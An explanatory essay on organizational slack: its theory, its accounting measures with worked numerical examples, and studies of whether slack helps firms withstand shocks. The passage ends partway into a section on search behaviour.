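Researchers call an environment munificent when it offers firms plentiful resources, such as growing demand, easy credit or a good supply of skilled workers. The usual reading of Cyert and March is that firms build up slack in munificent environments and draw it down in lean ones.

But firms can have good reasons to build up slack in bad times. Howard Aldrich suggested in 1979 that hoarding is probably less common in rich environments than in lean ones, presumably because people who expect plenty have less reason to hoard. Sigerstad gives the example of truck companies in 2002, which got around a new environmental rule by ordering vehicles before they needed them, even though their industry was doing badly. Another organization recruited extra staff during a lean period because it feared it couldn't find them once business improved.

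Sigerstad studied 127 suppliers of Ford, General Motors and DaimlerChrysler from 1992 to 1998 to see how much munificence matters in general. He measured munificence by the growth of each supplier's industry, using government figures such as shipments, employment and wages. He compared this with the growth of two kinds of slack relative to sales: unabsorbed slack (uncommitted resources such as cash) and absorbed slack (excess built into inventories and overhead).

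Industry growth alone accounted for at most about 1 percent of the variation in the growth of absorbed slack, and even less for unabsorbed slack. Some suppliers reduced their absorbed slack while their industries were growing, and only four added slack in shrinking industries. Sigerstad concludes that munificence has limited practical significance, and cites a 1991 study by McArthur and Nystrom that also found no connection.

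However, the study can't rule out a modest effect. It had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated for absorbed slack, and about a one-in-twenty chance for unabsorbed slack. When Sigerstad first took account of each firm's earlier slack and other characteristics, munificence did have a small, statistically significant effect on absorbed slack. Most of the suppliers' industries were also growing in these years, so the study provides very little evidence on how firms behave in lean times.

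A firm's initial level of slack predicted changes in slack much better. It accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in the growth of unabsorbed slack. Sigerstad takes this as a sign that managers' own strategies matter more than the environment. Some of this relationship is probably arithmetic, though, because he also used the starting year to calculate growth. A firm that happened to have a lot of cash in 1992 would tend to show a decline afterwards, whatever its managers intended.

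Testing the theory this way also has a more basic problem. Cyert and March said that slack appears when the environment improves faster than aspirations rise, not that slack keeps growing as long as the environment does. Suppose resources in the small model grow by 3 every period and demands close 30 percent of the gap. Slack then settles at 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10, because at that point demands also rise by 3 every period. If a firm starts with slack of 25, its slack falls toward 10 even though its resources grow every period.

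A supplier that lost slack in a growing industry doesn't necessarily contradict Cyert and March. Its workers' and owners' expectations may have been catching up with its success. A better test would measure those expectations, or at least compare changes in slack with changes in the rate of growth.

Sigerstad also raises the possibility that some firms get slack from other firms. Between 1992 and 1998, the three carmakers' inventories and overhead fell relative to sales, while their suppliers' seemed to rise, although the rise was not statistically significant. He suggests that the carmakers were moving stock to their suppliers, where they could still draw on it without owning it. A carmaker's own inventories would then understate the slack it relied on.

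If the carmakers were using their power to do this, the suppliers that depended on them most should have gained the most slack. But Sigerstad found that neither the share of a supplier's sales that went to the three companies nor the length of the relationship predicted how its slack changed.

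## Measuring absorbed, unabsorbed and potential slack

Sigerstad could only estimate his suppliers' slack from their accounts. Slack as Cyert and March defined it doesn't appear in any company's records, so the most common indicators come from the balance sheet and the profit and loss account, as *Relationship between slack resources and performance* notes.

To calculate slack, a researcher would need to know the least each member would accept to stay, which members have reason to hide. A machinist who earns $61,000 may not even know her own minimum until somebody offers her another job. Wolf argued in 1971, in a passage that Sigerstad quotes, that slack cannot be measured precisely because that would require perfect knowledge of every alternative and of what the firm's employees could ultimately achieve.

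Researchers therefore measure things that ought to rise or fall with slack.

### The main types

In *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack*, Bourgeois proposed several measures and developed one that uses published financial data, so a researcher could study hundreds of firms without visiting them. In 1983, he and Singh divided slack into three types by ease of recovery. Available slack consists of resources the firm hasn't committed to its operations, such as spare cash. Recoverable slack is already part of the firm's costs, for example as excess overhead, but the firm may be able to get it back in hard times. Potential slack is what the firm could raise from outside by borrowing or issuing shares.

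Their indicators of available and recoverable slack included net profit, dividends, cash, money owed by customers, inventory and administrative expenses, all divided by sales. For potential slack they suggested debt and the price/earnings ratio, which compares a company's share price with its profit per share. A company with a higher share price can issue fewer new shares to raise a given sum. But the ratio also rises when profits fall faster than the share price. If a company's shares drop from $40 to $20 and its earnings per share fall from $2 to 50 cents, the ratio doubles from 20 to 40, even though the company would probably find it harder to raise money.

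Dividends are also ambiguous. If a firm pays its owners $2 million more than it needs to, the excess counts as slack, but the firm can no longer redirect it.

Singh's *Performance, Slack, and Risk Taking in Organizational Decision Making* (1986) divided the slack inside a firm into two kinds, unabsorbed and absorbed, which roughly correspond to available and recoverable slack. *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* lists another scheme, from Finkelstein and Hambrick (1990), that separates slack a firm can use immediately from slack it must wait to use.

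In 1988, Mark Sharfman and three co-authors focused more on what a manager can do with a resource. They gave cash as an example of high-discretion slack, since a manager can spend it on almost anything, and unused capacity as an example of low-discretion slack, since a spare bottling line is useful for little besides filling more bottles. They also required slack to be visible to the manager and usable in the future. By this standard, forgotten parts in a warehouse don't count as slack until somebody finds them.

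The schemes overlap and can classify the same inventory differently. Under Sharfman's scheme, raw materials are high-discretion slack and finished goods are low-discretion slack, according to *The Research Venation Analysis and Future Prospects of Organizational Slack* (2022), a review of 958 papers. Sigerstad counted all inventory as absorbed slack, but the current ratio, a common measure of unabsorbed slack, normally includes all inventory too. The paint factory's 1,000 drums could therefore count toward absorbed slack in one study and unabsorbed slack in another.

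### The common ratios

Much of the research uses some version of these three ratios:

| Type of slack | Ratio | A higher figure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unabsorbed | Current assets ÷ current liabilities | More slack |
| Absorbed | Selling, general and administrative expense ÷ sales | More slack |
| Potential | Debt ÷ equity | Less slack |

The current ratio divides current assets, which are cash and anything the firm expects to turn into cash within a year, by current liabilities, the bills it must pay in that time. A ratio of 1 means the firm can just cover those bills, so anything above 1 looks like a reserve. Every firm needs some overhead, or selling, general and administrative expense, to support its sales, but a firm with an unusually large amount may be spending more than it needs. The debt-to-equity ratio compares what the firm has borrowed with the owners' stake in it, and a firm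 that has borrowed little can probably borrow more.

Debt to equity is easy to misread because some researchers invert it. Gruener and Raastad (2015), who studied German firms in an economic downturn, divided equity by total debt, so a higher figure meant more potential slack. A firm with debt to equity of 0.5 would score 2 on their measure. Debt to equity is also misleading when losses have made a firm's equity negative. Debt of $50 million and equity of minus $10 million give a ratio of −5, so a nearly bankrupt company would rank among those with the most potential slack unless the researcher removed it.

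Even a correct low debt figure can mislead, since some firms have no debt because no bank will lend to them. In 1984, the finance scholars Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf counted unused borrowing power as financial slack, along with cash, though they noted that managers sometimes choose not to use it. Sigerstad left potential slack out of his study because he regarded it as a hypothetical sum outside the firm's control, and therefore closer to a measure of the environment than of the firm.

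### Two firms with different kinds of slack

Suppose two firms in the same industry each have annual sales of $100 million, current liabilities of $20 million and equity of $50 million.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead to sales | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Current ratio | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Debt to equity | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Overhead ($m) | 25 | 15 |
| Current assets less current liabilities ($m) | 4 | 30 |
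| Debt ($m) | 45 | 10 |

Firm A has more absorbed slack, and Firm B has more unabsorbed and potential slack. If each suddenly needs $15 million next month, B can use its current assets, provided enough of them are cash, or it can borrow. If lenders will accept a debt-to-equity ratio of up to 1, B can borrow another $40 million and A only $5 million. Even with its $4 million of surplus current assets, A would be $6 million short. A could save $10 million a year by cutting its overhead to B's level, but it wouldn't have those savings by next month, and it would have to pay severance first.

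To get a single score, a researcher might measure how many standard deviations each firm is from the industry average on each ratio and add up the results. For example, the industry averages might be 0.20 for overhead, 1.85 for the current ratio and 0.55 for debt to equity, with standard deviations of 0.05, 1.3 and 0.7 respectively.

| Contribution to score | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead to sales | +1.0 | −1.0 |
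| Current ratio | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Debt to equity, with the sign reversed | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

Both firms score exactly average, although one would get through next month easily and the other might not. A researcher who forgot to reverse the sign on debt to equity would score A at 1 and B at −1, and might conclude that A was the firm with resources to spare.

Marlin and Geiger (2015), in *The organizational slack and performance relationship*, argue that managers should consider how they combine types of slack as well as how much of each they have. This gives researchers a reason to report the types separately.

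A combined score is more misleading when the types of slack don't rise and fall together. In a 1985 study that Sigerstad describes, Sharfman found that excess working capital, inventory and capacity were not positively correlated. A possible reason is that firms can substitute one form of slack for another, as Kmetz pointed out in 1980. When a firm spends spare cash on a bigger stock of parts, its inventory slack rises, but a researcher who looked only at cash would think its slack had fallen. Kmetz concluded that researchers should measure all the forms.

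Total slack can be meaningful even if its components are only weakly correlated. A family's wealth may consist of a house and savings even if people with expensive houses have no more savings than anyone else. But the house and savings can be added because both have a value in dollars. The ratios of overhead to sales and debt to equity have no common unit, so the weights in a combined score are somewhat arbitrary.

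The types of slack also seem to be linked to different results. *Organizational slack and firm performance during economic transitions* used a survey of 57 firms in China and accounting data on 1,532 to compare two theories. Organization theory, which predicts that slack helps a firm's performance despite its costs, was more accurate for unabsorbed slack. Agency theory, which predicts that slack breeds inefficiency, was more accurate for absorbed slack. *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations* found that slack's relationships with risk and performance were inconsistent across its measures of slack. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about slack by choosing different ratios.

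Financial indicators of slack may not all behave alike. *Financial Slack as Driver of Brazilian Firms' Growth* (2020) refined its indicators with confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether measures vary together as expected if they reflect the same underlying quantity. It still could not confirm that every form of financial slack affects growth.

### Finding a baseline

Bourgeois and Singh recognized that nobody knows what a firm's accounts would look like with no slack. Their solution was to study changes from year to year. Suppose a firm's overhead as a share of sales, x, consists of a necessary part n and an excess part s. Then

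change in x = change in n + change in s

If the necessary level, n, stays the same, the change in the observed level, x, equals the change in slack, so the researcher doesn't need to know n. For example, if overhead rises from 20 percent of sales to 23 percent, slack has grown by 3 percent of sales, whether the necessary level is 12 percent or 17 percent.

The difficulty is that n may change. Sigerstad asks whether rising administrative payments reflect more slack or a higher minimum cost of administration. A medical device company that starts selling in a second country will need more lawyers and regulatory staff. Its overhead may double before the new sales arrive, even though nobody receives more than necessary.

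A change in sales can also change the ratio, even if overhead stays the same. If a firm has $20 million of overhead and its sales fall from $100 million to $80 million, overhead rises from 20 to 25 percent of sales without the firm hiring anyone. Some of that increase may be real slack, because a smaller business needs fewer administrators. But some of those administrators may have to work harder to win back customers. *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations* found that recoverable slack was associated with organizational decline. If a study measures overhead relative to sales, falling sales alone could produce part of such an association.

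Comparing a firm with its industry accounts for differences in how much overhead, say, a supermarket and a software company need. The comparison assumes that firms within an industry have similar needs, and it can only detect slack that a firm's competitors don't share. If every firm in an industry wastes 5 percent of its sales, the average firm will appear to have no slack.

In her 1985 dissertation, *An examination of the relationship between financial slack and organizational strategy*, Spencer studied firms in two industries. According to Sigerstad, Spencer concluded that the dividing line between high-slack and low-slack firms might have to vary by industry, and that different measures of slack could give conflicting results for firms in the same industry.

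She also compared absolute measures, which use the level of slack, with the relative measures that Bourgeois had proposed. The absolute measures were consistently related to the firms' strategies, while the relationships for the relative measures were not statistically significant. A few years earlier, Marino and Lange had found more support for relative measures, several of which distinguished well between firms, while absolute measures agreed less with each other. Neither result shows which kind measures slack better. A firm that plans to buy its competitors may hold a lot of cash for that purpose, and that cash would be related to its strategy without being spare.

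Sigerstad's own figures illustrate how far the usual formulas are from a true zero. He used:

unabsorbed slack = (cash + receivables − current liabilities) ÷ sales

absorbed slack = (inventory + overhead) ÷ sales

His measure of unabsorbed slack ranged from about −1.33 to 0.74 and averaged 0.002, so the average supplier had almost none and some had negative slack. He points out that Cyert and March's theory doesn't allow for negative slack. The most likely explanation is that many firms pay for their operations with short-term loans, which count as current liabilities. He decided not to add the two measures together, partly because large negative values of one would cancel out the other.

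His measure of absorbed slack averaged 0.327, or about a third of sales. Most of that must have been ordinary inventory and salaries that the suppliers needed to operate rather than slack, so the figure is useful only for comparisons.

### Productive overhead and necessary cash

A sales office that brings in more than it costs isn't excess, but it still raises the overhead ratio. Research is harder to classify, since some accounting data include it in overhead. Finch argued in 1991 that research and development spending was slack because it gives a firm more capacity to innovate than it needs in the short run. By that reasoning, a drug company could eliminate a lot of slack by closing its laboratories, even though doing so might leave it without products to sell in ten years.

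The Chinese technology company Huawei is another case that fits the categories poorly. *The Research Venation Analysis and Future Prospects of Organizational Slack* says the company had prepared a "spare tire" plan, which included its chip business, HiSilicon, and credits the plan with helping Huawei recover after the American "Entity List" sanctions of 2019. The review argues that slack a company creates on purpose, as Huawei did, doesn't fit any of the existing types. Before the sanctions, an outsider reading Huawei's accounts could have taken the plan's cost for ordinary research or waste.

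Cash raises the opposite problem, because a company may already need the money it has in the bank. Suppose a biotechnology company has $60 million, spends $20 million a year, and expects no income for three years. Its current ratio could be very high, but it needs all of that cash to keep operating, since its scientists would leave if it stopped paying them.

Cash held as a precaution against bad years is harder to classify, because the company may need some of it to keep suppliers in the coalition. If suppliers would refuse to deliver on credit once the company's cash fell below $5 million, that $5 million isn't slack. Two companies with the same bank balance can therefore have different amounts of slack, depending on how much cash their suppliers require them to hold.

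Some managers also try to hide slack. Sharfman noted in 1985 that managers who want to protect themselves without being obvious "must use relatively untraceable slack". Owners may approve of hiding it. In a 1992 paper that Sigerstad describes, von der Fehr suggested that owners accept lower profits to discourage new competitors, and that firms disguise their profitability by turning profits into employee benefits and redundant resources. He added that firms might choose a less useful form of slack because it is harder to detect. If so, standard indicators will tend to miss the most carefully planned slack.

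### Asking managers and counting spare hours

Kmetz thought the variety of forms slack takes was a reason to ask managers about it, since they know where it is. He also saw they might be reluctant to answer, because admitting to slack can sound like admitting to bad management. Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati partly avoided this problem by asking managers how much output would suffer if their department lost a tenth of its time or budget. But a manager who suspects head office will read her answer has a reason to say output would suffer badly.

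Sigerstad cites a 1998 review by Dunk and Nouri in which 80 percent of managers admitted to putting slack in their budgets. The review suggested that between 20 and 40 percent of costs could be related to slack, while Wolf had put the figure at up to 25 percent of operating expenses. These estimates mostly concern budgetary slack, the difference between what managers ask for and what they expect to need. A department may pad its budget without overpaying anyone, and it may pay its suppliers too much even if it keeps strictly to its budget.

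One advantage of surveys over accounts is that they record how much slack managers think they have. In 1972 Odell proposed that executives judge their slack from their own impressions of the firm's resources and minimum needs, and they can only act on those impressions. A manager who thinks she can't spare anyone won't start a new project, even if three of her staff are idle. A survey could therefore predict her decision better than an accurate count of idle hours, even if it measured slack less accurately.

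Spare time is the hours a firm pays for minus the hours the work requires. If ten clerks are each paid for 40 hours a week and their work requires 340 hours in total, then 60 of the 400 paid hours, or 15 percent, are spare. But people often slow down to fill the time available, and then a record of their hours shows no idle time. Some idle time is also necessary and shouldn't be counted as spare. A fire crew, for example, may spend most of a shift waiting so that it can respond when a fire starts.

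Counting people can still reveal slack that the usual ratios miss. WheelsCo's two spare workers were roughly a tenth of its workforce. If they worked in the factory, accountants would normally include their wages in the cost of making wheels, so those wages wouldn't affect the overhead ratio.

### Reviews since 2024

These problems have accumulated as the literature has grown. Mount, Ertug and colleagues (2024), in *Reeling in the slack*, reviewed 229 studies that explicitly theorized about slack. They found that researchers categorized, theorized about and measured it unclearly and inconsistently. They also found that researchers characterized and treated seemingly identical kinds of slack differently, as happens with the paint factory's inventory. Studies therefore can't easily build on one another.

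They propose organizing the research by two dimensions, availability and fungibility. A resource is available if the firm can reach it and fungible if the firm can put it to many uses. Cash in the firm's own account is both. A specialized machine that stands idle is available but not very fungible. Money that a bank would lend next month is fungible once it arrives, but it isn't available yet. The older schemes tend to mix these properties, since "unabsorbed" usually suggests both. Separating them helps to explain why an idle bottling line and an overstaffed head office are different problems, even though both are hard to turn into cash, but it doesn't measure how much of either is excess.

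Freitas, Serra and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of research on resource slack and future directions*, set out to explain why findings on slack and performance remain inconsistent after four decades. From 340 articles in 167 journals, they identified 98 with significant conceptual relationships, judging by the sources they shared. A factor analysis put 84 of these in a traditional group concerned with performance and resource allocation, and 14 in a newer group concerned with topics such as environmental uncertainty. The analysis shows how researchers cluster, but it doesn't test whether the ratios they use measure slack.

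The question is still open, and the same journal published another review in June 2026. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists it as *An integrative review and research agenda on organizational slack*, by Depino-Besada and three co-authors. According to its subtitle, the review addresses the field's assumptions and "conflicted theoretical proposals".

### Excess payments in the accounts

None of the common indicators measures excess payments to coalition members, which Cyert and March put at the center of their theory. The firm in the earlier example had $13 million of slack, with $8 million in the bank and $5 million in excess payments. The $8 million would raise its current ratio. Of the excess payments, $1 million went to managers, whose pay is normally part of overhead. The accounts would show that managers received $5 million in total, but not that they would have stayed for $4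 million.

The other $4 million would not appear in overhead. If the workers who received an extra $2 million were in the factory, their wages would count as a cost of production. The owners' extra $2 million was a dividend, which accountants don't treat as an expense. If the firm also charged customers less than they were willing to pay, its accounts would show only lower sales revenue, which would raise the ratio of overhead to sales and make the firm's administration look more wasteful than it was. Policy commitments, such as a promise to keep a laboratory open, may not appear in the accounts until the firm has to spend money on them.

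A researcher could estimate how much of employees' pay is slack by comparing it with what similar people earn elsewhere, or by watching what happens when a firm cuts it. If a firm reduces wages by 5 percent and nobody leaves over the next two years, at least 5 percent was probably excess. But some employees may stay because other firms are cutting wages too, and others may stay but put in less effort. Studies that use cash or the current ratio avoid these difficulties by measuring the firm's reserve, but they provide little evidence about whether overpaying people holds a coalition together.

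## Whether firms with slack withstand shocks better

In 1975, anesthesiologists in the San Francisco area went on strike over the rising cost of malpractice insurance. Hospitals had to postpone much of their surgery and lost the income from it. Alan Meyer, an organization researcher, followed 19 hospitals through the strike and published the results in 1982. He called this kind of sudden, temporary disruption an environmental jolt.

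If slack works as an emergency reserve, hospitals with more of it should have come through the strike more easily. Meyer distinguished between absorbing a shock and learning from it. A hospital absorbs the shock if it uses its savings to keep paying its nurses while the operating rooms are empty, and learns from it if it finds a better way to schedule surgery during the strike and keeps using it afterwards. In Meyer's account, slack mattered for absorption, while learning depended more on a hospital's beliefs about itself and on its formal structure. Overall, strategy and beliefs predicted the hospitals' responses better than slack did. The study covered a small sample and a single strike, and the doctors came back, so a hospital could return to normal just by waiting.

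In a 1997 paper, Joseph Cheng and Idalene Kesner studied how US airlines responded to shifts in their environment. They expected the effect of slack to depend on how an airline allocated its resources. Airlines with more slack responded more if they directed resources toward customers and markets, but less if they concentrated on internal efficiency. Slack therefore seems to have strengthened whatever tendency an airline already had. But a large response isn't necessarily a good one, since opening twenty new routes in a bad year could add to an airline's losses.

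### Slack measured before the shock

A firm's cash during a crisis partly reflects how badly the crisis has hurt it, so researchers need to measure slack before the crisis to find out whether it helps.

Gruener and Raastad (2015), in *Financial Slack and Firm Performance during Economic Downturn*, studied 322 German companies with annual sales above €50 million. They compared each company's average slack from 2004 to 2007 with its average return on assets (profit relative to everything the company owns) from 2008 to 2010, taking account of its return in 2007.

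The current ratio, their measure of unabsorbed slack, had no significant effect, but overhead had a positive one. In their simpler model, a company whose overhead was higher by 20 percent of sales, roughly one standard deviation, had a return about half a percentage point higher. This is a modest difference, since the average return in the downturn was 6.2 percent. Before the adjustment for 2007, companies with more overhead had lower returns during the downturn than other companies. Their returns were still higher than their earlier profits would have predicted. Slack may have protected them, or they may have had less profit to lose.

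The result for potential slack is harder to interpret. According to the study's abstract, high debt before the crisis hurt performance, which would mean that unused borrowing power helped. But in the simpler model, companies with more debt did better. A second model allows the relationship to curve, and its predicted return is lowest when potential slack is 64. The companies ranged from 2 to 97. Because the curve is symmetrical, a company at 97 would have the same predicted return as an otherwise identical company at 31. The average company was at 46, where a little more borrowing power goes with a lower return. The study therefore gives weak support to the idea that low debt protects a firm.

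Other studies of downturns, which Gruener and Raastad summarize, also disagree about cash:

- Wan and Yiu (2009) found that unabsorbed slack improved the performance of firms in Hong Kong and Singapore during the Asian crisis of the late 1990s.
- Latham and Braun, in papers from 2008 and 2009, concluded that slack can help firms in a recession, based on US software companies after 2001.
- Meier, Bozec and Laurin (2013) found that high cash before the 2008 crisis didn't help US firms' share returns, while high debt hurt them.
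- Simutin (2010) found that the shares of firms with excess cash did worse in market downturns.

Part of the disagreement may come from how studies measure slack. The current ratio counts unsold goods and unpaid customer bills, which are harder to turn into cash when customers are in trouble. The paint factory from earlier could look very liquid by this measure because its unsold paint had piled up.

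The COVID-19 pandemic was a clearer test because sales in some industries stopped within weeks and few firms could have prepared for it. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Kevin Rageth and René Stulz (2021) studied the fall in US share prices at the start of the pandemic. Firms with a lot of cash and little debt lost 9.7 percentage points less of their value than others in the same industry, making their drop about a quarter smaller. The difference persisted when prices recovered, and cash was worth more to firms that the pandemic hit harder. This is better evidence than the German study that slack cushions firms against shocks, although share prices show what investors expected rather than which firms survived.

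Kevin Hendricks, Vinod Singhal and Rongrong Zhang (2009) examined 307 supply disruptions that publicly traded firms announced between 1987 and 1998. Share prices fell less when the firm had more slack in its supply chain. The sample could understate the benefit of holding inventory. If a fire at a supplier's plant stops deliveries for two weeks and the firm has three weeks of parts, it may have nothing to announce.

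### New firms in slow-growing industries

Firms also face hardships other than shocks. Bradley, Shepherd and Wiklund, in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments*, followed 951 Swedish manufacturing firms that started in 1994, using data through 2002. They compared each firm's cash with the average for its industry and looked at its operating profit a year later. They called an industry hostile if its sales were growing slowly, and dynamic if its sales growth was unstable.

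The table gives the change in profit when a firm's cash goes from one standard deviation below average to one above.

| Industry | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1.4 times higher | Sixfold decrease |
| Unstable | 2.3 times higher | 2.1 times higher |

Cash therefore helped in three of the four environments, and it helped more when growth was slow, in both stable and unstable industries. Bradley and colleagues report the largest effect in stable, slow-growing industries, although the multiple there is only 1.4. Both can be true because a multiple depends on where profit starts. For example, a rise from 10 to 14 is a multiple of only 1.4, but it adds more profit than a rise from 1 to 2.3.

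Their explanation is that a growing or changing industry gives firms opportunities and attracts outside investors, while a new firm in a stagnant industry must pay to create its own opportunities. Having the money to do that is a different benefit from being able to get through a bad month. Almost all of these firms had much less cash than was normal in their industries, so the study mostly compares very little slack with slightly more, and its findings may not apply to an established company with $500 million in the bank.

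### Good managers and missing firms

Good management could explain why firms with slack do better in a crisis, just as it could explain why they might have less conflict. Controlling for earlier profits, as the German study did, removes some of this problem. Bradley and colleagues found much the same pattern when they checked their results with a model that included past performance. But neither method can account for cases such as a finance director who saw trouble coming, raised cash and also canceled a bad acquisition.

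One solution is to find firms that differ in slack for reasons unrelated to how well they are managed. Heitor Almeida and three co-authors (2012) used the dates when long-term debt came due. A firm that borrowed for ten years in 1997 had to repay or refinance in late 2007, just as credit was becoming scarce, while a firm that borrowed two years later had more time. Neither could have foreseen the credit crisis when it borrowed. Firms with a lot of debt due right after the third quarter of 2007 cut their quarterly investment more than similar firms whose debt came due after 2008, and the difference was 2.5 percent of their capital. This is convincing evidence that financial slack affects what a firm does in a crisis, though it concerns investment and not survival.

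Unused borrowing power can be an unreliable cushion. According to Gruener and Raastad, Ivashina and Scharfstein (2009) found that bank lending to large US borrowers fell by as much as 47 percent in the financial crisis. A firm that counted on borrowing in an emergency might have found that its bank was in trouble at the same time.

The second problem is that failed firms disappear from the data. Suppose 100 firms with slack and 100 lean ones enter a recession.

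| | Firms with slack | Lean firms |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 90 | 60 |
| Average return of survivors | 4% | 6% |
| Average return, counting each failure as −20% | 1.6% | −4.4% |

A researcher who looked only at surviving firms would conclude that lean firms did better, because the weakest lean firms had already closed. Any study that averages returns over several years of a crisis is open to this error, since a company that closed in 2009 has no return for 2010.

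Firms can disappear from a sample quickly. *Environmental Jolts and Industry Revolutions* (Meyer, Brooks and Goes, 1990) describes a study of 30 hospitals around San Francisco Bay during a later upheaval in health care. In the six weeks before the first round of interviews, two of the hospitals merged and other organizations acquired three. A study that began two months later and included only independent hospitals would have missed these five. They were not necessarily all failures, since a buyer may want a hospital because it has money in the bank. The missing cases can therefore bias the result in either direction.

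The Swedish study dealt with this better than most. It started with every new firm in the chosen industries and estimated each one's chance of remaining in the data. It then gave more weight to the remaining firms that resembled those that had dropped out. A firm with a one-in-four chance of remaining would count four times. This works only if the data capture the reasons firms leave. If the firms that closed had worse products, and nothing in the data reflects that, the weights won't correct for it.

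### Money and people

Cash and surplus staff protect a firm against different shocks. If orders stop, the firm can pay its bills from cash, but surplus staff make those bills larger. If orders suddenly double or a tenth of the workforce falls ill, surplus staff can help at once, while cash helps only if the firm can find someone to hire.

The head of human resources at WeldingCo, one of the two French companies that Deschaintre and Bernier-Khedache studied, thought money was a poor substitute for experienced welders. Replacing a retiring worker could require someone with ten years of experience, and he said the company had to train such people itself. A reserve of spare welders would therefore take years to rebuild. The company could pay subcontractors instead, but they were expensive and took the skills they developed with them when they left.

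The same number of surplus employees may be worth a lot in one firm and very little in another, and the overhead ratio can't show this difference.

### Whether a cushion delays necessary change

Many writers think slack makes firms slow to react. *Organizational Buffering* (Lynn, 2005) reviews this argument along with the case for protecting parts of an organization from outside disturbance. Critics of buffers point out that full warehouses can make employees feel safe when their market is disappearing. They also argue that people who deal directly with customers and suppliers notice changes sooner. Michael Porter found in 1990 that countries short of some resource often came to lead the world in an industry, apparently because the shortage forced firms to innovate.

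Slack can delay a firm's response to a shock. A firm that is losing money must act right away if it has no reserves, but if it has three years of cash, its managers can put off acting for most of that time by arguing that sales will recover. The chief executive of WheelsCo, a French wheel maker, waited deliberately when work was scarce. He said he would not cut temporary staff unless the shortage lasted three or four months and several indicators confirmed it.

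Keeping surplus workers through a downturn makes sense if the downturn is likely to pass. Suppose a firm's surplus workers cost $0.5 million a month. Dismissing them would cost $2 million in severance, and replacing them later would cost $3 million. The firm has enough cash to wait six months, by which time orders will either have returned for good or be gone forever.

| | Orders return | Orders never return |
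|---|---|---|
| Dismiss workers now | $5m | $2m |
| Wait six months | $3m | $5m |

If *p* is the chance that orders return, waiting has a lower expected cost when

3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) < 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *p* > 0.6. A firm without cash has to dismiss the workers even when it is 90 percent sure that orders will return. A firm with cash can make the right choice, but it can also wait when the chance is only 10 percent, which would cost it $4.8 million on average instead of $2.3 million. The reserve makes both the good delay and the bad one possible.

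The objection is therefore strongest for permanent changes. After the doctors' strike, hospitals could return to something like their old routines. In the later upheaval, Meyer and colleagues found that their original framework no longer worked, because they had assumed hospitals were trying to get back to a stable position, and there no longer was one. A hospital would have wasted its reserves by waiting for the old conditions to return, but might have done well by using them to open outpatient clinics.

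Managers often can't tell at the time which kind of change they are facing. Lynn distinguishes between useful buffers, which protect the parts of an organization that need stability while it keeps adapting, and harmful ones, which make it less sensitive to change. He admits that these categories are somewhat circular and don't show when a buffer is too large. A manager in 2007 could not have used them to decide whether to keep the extra staff.

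The direct evidence is mixed. Cheng and Kesner's study of airlines supports both sides, depending on where the airlines put their resources. Simutin found that cash-rich firms invested more but were no more profitable later, which fits the worry that they use money carelessly. The Swedish firms in stable, fast-growing industries had lower profits when they held more cash.

On the other side, Lynn cites a 2003 study by Sorenson in which firms that made more of their own inputs outperformed their rivals because buffering kept their knowledge accurate for longer. He also suggests that some leading companies fail in sudden upheavals because they are too closely tied to their existing customers, in which case more exposure to those customers would have made matters worse. Because training takes time, a firm with no spare staff may see the need for change but be unable to act on it.

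None of these studies directly compares how long rich and poor firms take to abandon a failing business. A study of declining industries could do that by recording when each firm closed its first plant, how much cash it had beforehand, and whether demand came back.

### Survival without agreement

A firm can survive a shock because of its slack even if the slack does nothing to reduce conflict inside the firm. A carpenter who works alone and has six months of savings will probably get through a recession better than one who has none, though she has no coalition to hold together. A company of 10,000 people can likewise use its cash to pay rent and interest.

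Slack can also protect a firm without reducing internal conflict. It can let the firm buy equipment cheaply while competitors are short of money, or keep production running when a delivery is late. Bradley and colleagues list less internal conflict among the benefits that earlier writers attributed to slack, but they measured only profit and, as a check, sales growth. The German and COVID-19 studies didn't measure conflict either.

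The hospitals Meyer studied are an unusual case because the shock was itself a dispute involving members of the coalition. Doctors, whom the hospitals needed, had stopped working over insurance premiums, which even a hospital with large reserves had little power to change. Slack could cover some of a hospital's losses without resolving the dispute.

A firm may also survive by putting the burden on one group. WheelsCo kept its two spare workers, but it cut back on temporary workers and later began hiring them again. The temporary workers were probably less grateful than the permanent staff, and the company's survival is not evidence of how they felt.

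Research on US airlines after the attacks of September 11, 2001, comes closer to the coalition theory. Jody Hoffer Gittell and three colleagues (2006) found that airlines with smaller financial reserves before the attacks tended to lay off more people, and that layoffs slowed an airline's recovery over the next four years. They argued that reserves help an airline preserve good relations with its employees, which help it recover. This is roughly what Cyert and March would expect, since the airline uses its reserves to keep a commitment to a group it needs.

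However, the study covers only a small group of large airlines, and those that avoided layoffs also tended to have better business models. Good relations with employees could have come first, by making an airline profitable enough to build up savings. Layoffs are also an imperfect measure of conflict, because an airline might avoid them and still have a long pay dispute with its pilots.

If slack helps firms survive by reducing conflict, it should help more in a crisis where several powerful groups make competing demands, such as at an airline with strong unions and impatient shareholders, than in a firm that one family owns and runs without much opposition. If both kinds of firm gain equally from the same amount of cash, the simpler explanation is that the cash helps them pay their bills.

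## Slack, search and risk-taking around aspiration levels

A firm that has money left after paying its bills can spend it looking for improvements, such as a new product or a cheaper process. But firms in trouble also search, often harder, because they need a solution. Researchers who follow Cyert and March therefore distinguish problemistic search, which starts when results fall below the aspiration level, from slack search, which happens because spare resources allow it, when nobody has a pressing problem to solve.

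### How the two kinds of search work

Suppose a company that makes water pumps misses its profit target, mostly because customers are returning one model with a leaking seal. Cyert and March expected people to search first near the symptom and near what the firm already does, so the engineers will try a different seal long before anyone asks whether to stop making that pump. Suzuki (2013), in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, adds that the people who experience a problem most directly search most effectively, so the factory should work on faulty products and the sales department on missed sales. Senior managers will approve a proposal if it promises to fix the leak. The search ends when the leak stops or when people get used to lower profits.

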